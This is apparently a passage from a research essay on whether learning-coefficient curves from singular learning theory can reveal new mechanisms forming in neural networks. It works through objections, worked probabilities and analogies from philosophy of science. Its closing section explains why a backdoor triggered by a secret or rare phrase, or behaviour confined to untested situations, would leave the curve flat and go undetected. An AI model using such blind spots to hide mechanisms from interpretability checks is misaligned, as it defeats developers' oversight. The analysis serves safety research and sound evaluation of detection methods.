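Both objections depend on how likely a test would be to succeed even if the reading were wrong. Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to the claim that changes in the curve mark changes in mechanism. In an easy test, the network changes so much that most measures will move whether or not the claim is true, so a match should raise that probability only a little. A match in a hard test should raise it more, because it is unlikely unless the claim is true.

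| Test | Chance of a match if the claim is true | Chance of a match if it is false | Belief after a match | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| hard | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |

The belief after a match is the first probability divided by the sum of the first and second. For the easy test this is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54%, so a match hardly changes the person's mind.

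About nine independent successes on easy tests would provide as much evidence as one success on a hard test, and the published tests are far from independent. An easy test is much more informative when it fails, and the drift at low sparsity in the 2026 rerun of the toy model was arguably such a failure.

Researchers can lower the second probability in the table without using a larger network. In a 3-million-parameter transformer, they can predict which head will change and in which direction, and choose a change that does not appear in the loss or the Fisher trace. For this reason, predicting that induction heads would have higher estimates on code was a harder test than matching a stage to a circuit. The first two objections therefore show that most tests so far were too easy, and better tests could fix this.

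### Many transitions at once

A large model may form so many mechanisms at once that no single one is visible in its curve. Greenblatt noted that every transition he knew of took up more than about 5% of training, measured on a logarithmic scale of steps. If that is typical, whether a curve has any plateaus depends on how many mechanisms the model forms.

If ten circuits each take 5% of the run to form and start at random times, there is a 60% chance at any given moment that none is forming, so the curve is often flat and its climbs stand out. With 1,000 such circuits, about 50 are forming at any moment. If each raises the coefficient equally, the slope typically varies by only about 14% around its average, and one circuit accounts for 2% of that average. The curve is then nearly a straight climb, even though every circuit forms in a distinct stage. These numbers are also only illustrative,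 but this kind of overlap would explain why the whole-model curves of the larger Pythia models looked so smooth.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, report that mechanisms start at clustered rather than random times. For instance, induction heads and heads that follow grammatical structure can specialize in the same part of training, so a rise in the learning-coefficient curve at that point could come from either.

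Murfet accepted the concern and offered the refined coefficients as a response. He told AXRP that he expects transitions affecting every part of a model and every kind of input to be rare, though the switch to learning from context may be one. His hypothesis is that most transitions involve only some of the weights and some of the data, so a curve for the right component on the right data would still show a clear stage. The results for the two induction heads in the small language model support this, since their curves on code peaked several thousand steps apart, a difference that was not visible in the whole-model curve.

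Under this reply, the difficulty becomes choosing which components and data to examine. Examining each of Pythia-1B's 144 components on 100 kinds of text would take 14,400 curves. If 1% of the curves showed a misleading change, the engineer would have 144 false alarms to investigate. Redundant components make the search larger, because their importance may appear only when the sampler moves them together. There are 10,296 possible pairs of components and 487,344 possible groups of three, even before the data is divided by kind of text.

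Other methods could narrow the search. Barez and colleagues describe POLCA, which groups training examples whose losses change in similar ways during training and finds concepts that a model learned abruptly even though the overall loss showed no sudden change. An engineer could use these groups to choose the data for refined coefficients. But POLCA would already have revealed that something had changed, so the coefficient would have to add information about where or how the change happened.

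Individual components may also show no clear stage. In controlled experiments that Barez and colleagues cite, many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the sharp improvement in the model. Smooth curves for all the heads would have been correct, but none would have shown when the capability appeared.

Greenblatt expects the behaviours that matter most for safety to involve many small changes across a large share of the parameters. If he is right, no choice of component would isolate them. Neither his hypothesis nor Murfet's about how large models learn follows from the theory. Researchers chose to study induction heads and bracket matching partly because those mechanisms are compact enough to find, so evidence from them cannot show which hypothesis is right.

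### Matches found afterwards

In a survey, Barez and colleagues judge the evidence for the learning coefficient to be "largely retrospective". Researchers have estimated the curve for a finished run, marked the transitions and matched them with events they already knew about. The survey finds no case of anyone using the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened, but it makes the same criticism of nearly all research on internal early-warning signs.

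Researchers have forecast some abilities without using learning coefficients. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. One group measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and used the result to predict from small models whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. To be useful, a learning-coefficient forecast would have to be better than this method or work where it cannot.

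Some evidence suggests that internal signs could come early enough to be useful. The survey describes language models in which attention heads began to follow grammatical structure before accuracy on a grammar test improved, and others in which circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was on a plateau. But researchers had to know what they were looking for, and many such measures come from taking apart the finished mechanism and then looking for its traces in earlier checkpoints. By contrast, estimating the learning coefficient requires only the current checkpoint and some data, so an engineer could compute it during training and record a judgement before anyone examines the model.

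That judgement can be prospective without being a forecast, as long as it comes before the evidence used to check it. An engineer who reads a climb as a new mechanism is claiming that something has already happened. The discovery of the multigram circuit partly met this standard, because the estimates pointed to particular heads before path patching confirmed their connection. The parentheses experiment went further and predicted which rule new networks would learn, though one of its two predictions about the estimates themselves was wrong. The survey's criticism is correct for transitions, but the coefficient has sometimes done more than explain known results.

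Forecasting a transition would also require some feature of the curve that reliably precedes it. The free energy formula compares two solutions after both have been identified, so it gives no information about a solution that nobody has found yet. The lack of forecasts therefore doesn't count against reading the curve as a detector, although the lack of detections made before the check does. Researchers could make such detections with the models they already have.

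### A theorem about infinite data

Another objection concerns the theory itself. The online essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that Watanabe's formulas become exact with enough data, but argues that in networks with many parameters, the error at a realistic amount of data could be enormous. The formulas also depend on the exact shape of the loss, so a tiny imperfection can change their result.

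In the loss K = w⁴ + 0.001w², the second term is larger than the first when w is very close to zero, so the learning coefficient is 1/2. Without that term it would be 1/4. But the second term matters only when the tolerance is well below about one millionth. At an inverse temperature nβ of 1,000, with weak localization, an estimate would still be close to 1/4. A trained network may have a great many directions like this, in which changing a parameter has a tiny but nonzero effect. Its exact coefficient could then be close to the maximum throughout training and reveal very little.

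One possible reply draws on Chen and Murfet's comparison of the inverse temperature to a dial that sets the resolution. At a coarse resolution, the flat floor of the valley is the relevant structure, and the estimate of 1/4 describes it better than the exact coefficient does. The engineer is then plotting an effective coefficient, which depends on the chosen resolution.

This answer defends the measurement but gives up some of the argument from theory. Theorems about the limit do not guarantee that an effective coefficient will behave the same way at every size, so the case for transfer has to rest on experiments. The objection does more to weaken Murfet's claim about inductive strength than to weaken the practice of reading curves.

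### The extrapolator's circle

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem in medicine and economics. For example, researchers test a substance on rats when they cannot ethically test it on people. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, by the cognitive scientist Trott, explains a circle that the philosopher Daniel Steel identified in this practice. To justify applying the results to humans, researchers need to know that rats and humans are alike in the relevant ways. But if they knew enough about humans to establish that, they might already know whether the substance harms people, which would make the rat tests unnecessary.

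To know that a climb in a frontier model's learning-coefficient curve means what it meant in a small transformer, an engineer would have to know which circuits formed during the climb, and an engineer who already knew that would not need the curve.

One way to avoid the circle is to assume that the two cases are alike until evidence shows a difference. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know the least. The assumption would also have misled anyone who extended the bracket-matching results in Pythia-1B to other inputs, because geometry and ablation agreed much less on natural text.

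Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps of a process in an animal, then compare the animal with the target, such as humans, only at the steps where the two are likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. Rats, mice and humans process it similarly at first. In a second phase, mice make it harmless very effectively, but rats and humans do not. Human cells in a dish also developed the same kind of mutation seen in rats. Researchers concluded that rats were the better guide to humans without tracing the whole process in a living person.

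Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains why comparing only some steps can be enough. If every effect of aflatoxin on cancer passes through one late step, and aflatoxin changes that step in humans as it does in rats, then any differences at earlier steps were not large enough to block its influence. Khosrowi adds that at least one philosopher doubts whether the aflatoxin research escaped the circle.

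Reading a learning-coefficient curve involves a comparable chain. When a circuit forms, the model's predictions come to depend on certain parameters. Displacing those parameters then raises the loss, and the sampler records the rise. A circuit therefore affects the estimate only through how the loss responds to displacement. An engineer can examine that step in a frontier model without knowing any of its circuits, for instance by checking that the sampler's draws preserve the model's predictions and that the curve does not simply mirror the loss. The standard sampler failed such checks in Pythia-1B, so they can expose a bad measurement without a ground truth.

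Developers could also compare the few circuits that are easy to recognize at any size. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tracks previous-token attention heads in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. In nearly all the runs, strong attention to the previous token appeared at around step 1,000. A single smooth curve against the logarithm of the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention. Larger models developed this attention somewhat earlier and more steeply. The position of the head varied much more, so findings about timing carried over better than findings about a particular layer.

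If the same regularity holds in frontier models, their developers can find these heads from attention patterns and check whether the refined coefficients change when the heads form. This would test the curve in the frontier model itself, using a mechanism whose formation is easy to date. Trott notes that attention patterns are not enough to establish what a head does, so the developers would still need some ablations.

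The analogy fails because Steel's method supports the claim that a cause can produce an effect in the target, while the engineer wants to infer from an effect that one particular cause produced it. In the aflatoxin research, the rival cause was hepatitis B, which was common in the same populations and also leads to liver cancer. Researchers could measure infection, and they found that the link with aflatoxin remained after they allowed for it. A learning-coefficient curve has several rival causes, including growing weights, a new mix of data and a checkpoint where the loss still has a slope. Some of these are easy to measure, but nobody has a complete list.

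Khosrowi also notes a limit on the method. It is easier to explain cancers that have already occurred than to predict the effect of something new. If nobody has ever distributed bed nets in a region, data from that region cannot show whether people will sleep under them or use them for fishing. Interpreting a climb that has already happened is closer to explaining past cancers, since researchers can examine the curve and the checkpoints. Predicting how the curve will respond to a mechanism that no existing model contains is the harder kind of problem, because a developer can study known parts of the mechanism separately but has no earlier instance to compare it with.

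### Thermometers without a standard

Early researchers on heat had to decide whether their thermometers were accurate before they had an accurate thermometer. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. Measuring temperature by the expansion of mercury requires a law relating the two. Testing that law requires measuring temperature some other way, but every other thermometer relies on a law of its own.

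Thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed widely in between. According to figures from Chang's book, reproduced in lecture notes from NYU, when the mercury thermometer read 50°C, the alcohol one read 44°C and the one filled with water read 26°C.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without a standard to compare them against. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed when he varied details that should not matter. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports that mercury thermometers made of different glass diverged by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C. The test ruled out types that gave several values for one temperature, but it didn't prove the air thermometer correct.

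The same test works for the learning coefficient. Researchers can vary the sampler, its step size, the length of the chains and the localization strength, and see which features of a curve remain. The absolute estimates for Pythia-1B fail this test because they depended heavily on when the sampler stopped, but the ranking of components does much better. The test is especially useful because it doesn't require knowing the true coefficient. Murfet told AXRP that he didn't see how anyone could confirm the accuracy of estimates in larger models without fundamental advances in theory.

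Deep linear networks can be used to check a sampler, much as freezing and boiling water can be used to check a thermometer, because the right answer is known. The analogy is imperfect because Regnault could move the same thermometer from ice to a hot bath, whereas a sampler tuned on a linear network needs new settings for a transformer, which in effect makes it a different instrument.

Agreement can also mislead when instruments share a fault. If every sampler moves the parameters so far that the model stops working, all of them will return the upside-down loss curve and agree almost perfectly. Thermometers based on different substances had different faults, so their agreement was better evidence. The closest equivalent for networks would be agreement between sampling, compression and direct measurements of volume, but all three depend on how the loss or the predictions change when the parameters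 are moved, so they could still share a fault.

The history of measuring high temperatures is closer to the problem of frontier models. According to other notes from NYU, Regnault's comparisons reached only about 340°C, far below the heat of a pottery kiln. The potter Josiah Wedgwood had measured kiln temperatures by how much pieces of clay shrank, without good reason to think that clay shrinks in proportion to temperature. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. In Chang's account, each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with one another. Scientists still came to reject Wedgwood's figures, which were much too high.

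This precedent is encouraging because people used several methods with overlapping ranges to extend a measurement beyond its tested range, without a standard at the far end. The equivalent would be to apply the same curve-reading procedure at 3 million parameters, then 160 million, a billion and beyond, checking it against interventions at each size before going further. A single jump from the smallest transformer to a frontier model would lack these intermediate checks.

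The thermometer case also differs because scientists could partly decide what temperature would mean, and they adjusted the concept as their instruments improved. The learning coefficient already has an exact mathematical definition, so different samplers can give the same estimate and all be wrong. Researchers could instead define a new quantity as the estimate at certain fixed settings. The estimate would then be accurate by definition, but they could no longer rely on Watanabe's theorems and would have to show from experiments alone that the new quantity tracks mechanisms.

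### What better tests could not fix

Most of these arguments describe obstacles that harder tests, more model sizes or better controls could reduce. The problem of overlapping transitions is different because it depends on how large models are organized. If a dangerous behaviour is spread thinly across most of a network, learning-coefficient curves will not isolate it, though they might still work for more compact mechanisms. Tests on existing models could show how common each kind of mechanism is.

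The coefficient's definition makes it insensitive to one kind of mechanism. Suppose a model has learned to respond to a secret phrase that never occurs in the data used for sampling. Changing the parameters in ways that affect only this response leaves the loss on those data unchanged, so the response adds nothing to the coefficient, however accurate the estimate is.

A rare phrase is nearly as hard to detect. If a direction has a curvature of 1 on texts that contain the phrase and zero on all others, and one text in a million contains it, the curvature on the whole dataset is one millionth. With τr² at 10,000, the finite-temperature formula gives this direction a contribution of about 0.005 to the estimate, compared with almost 0.5 if every text contained the phrase. Sampling only on texts that contain the phrase would solve the problem, but the engineer would first have to know the phrase.

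The same applies to a model that behaves differently only in situations its developers did not think to include in the sampling data. This is close to the case Greenblatt had in mind, and a stronger version of his objection holds here. A flat learning-coefficient curve cannot rule out a mechanism that the sampling data never activate, however many tests on known circuits succeed.
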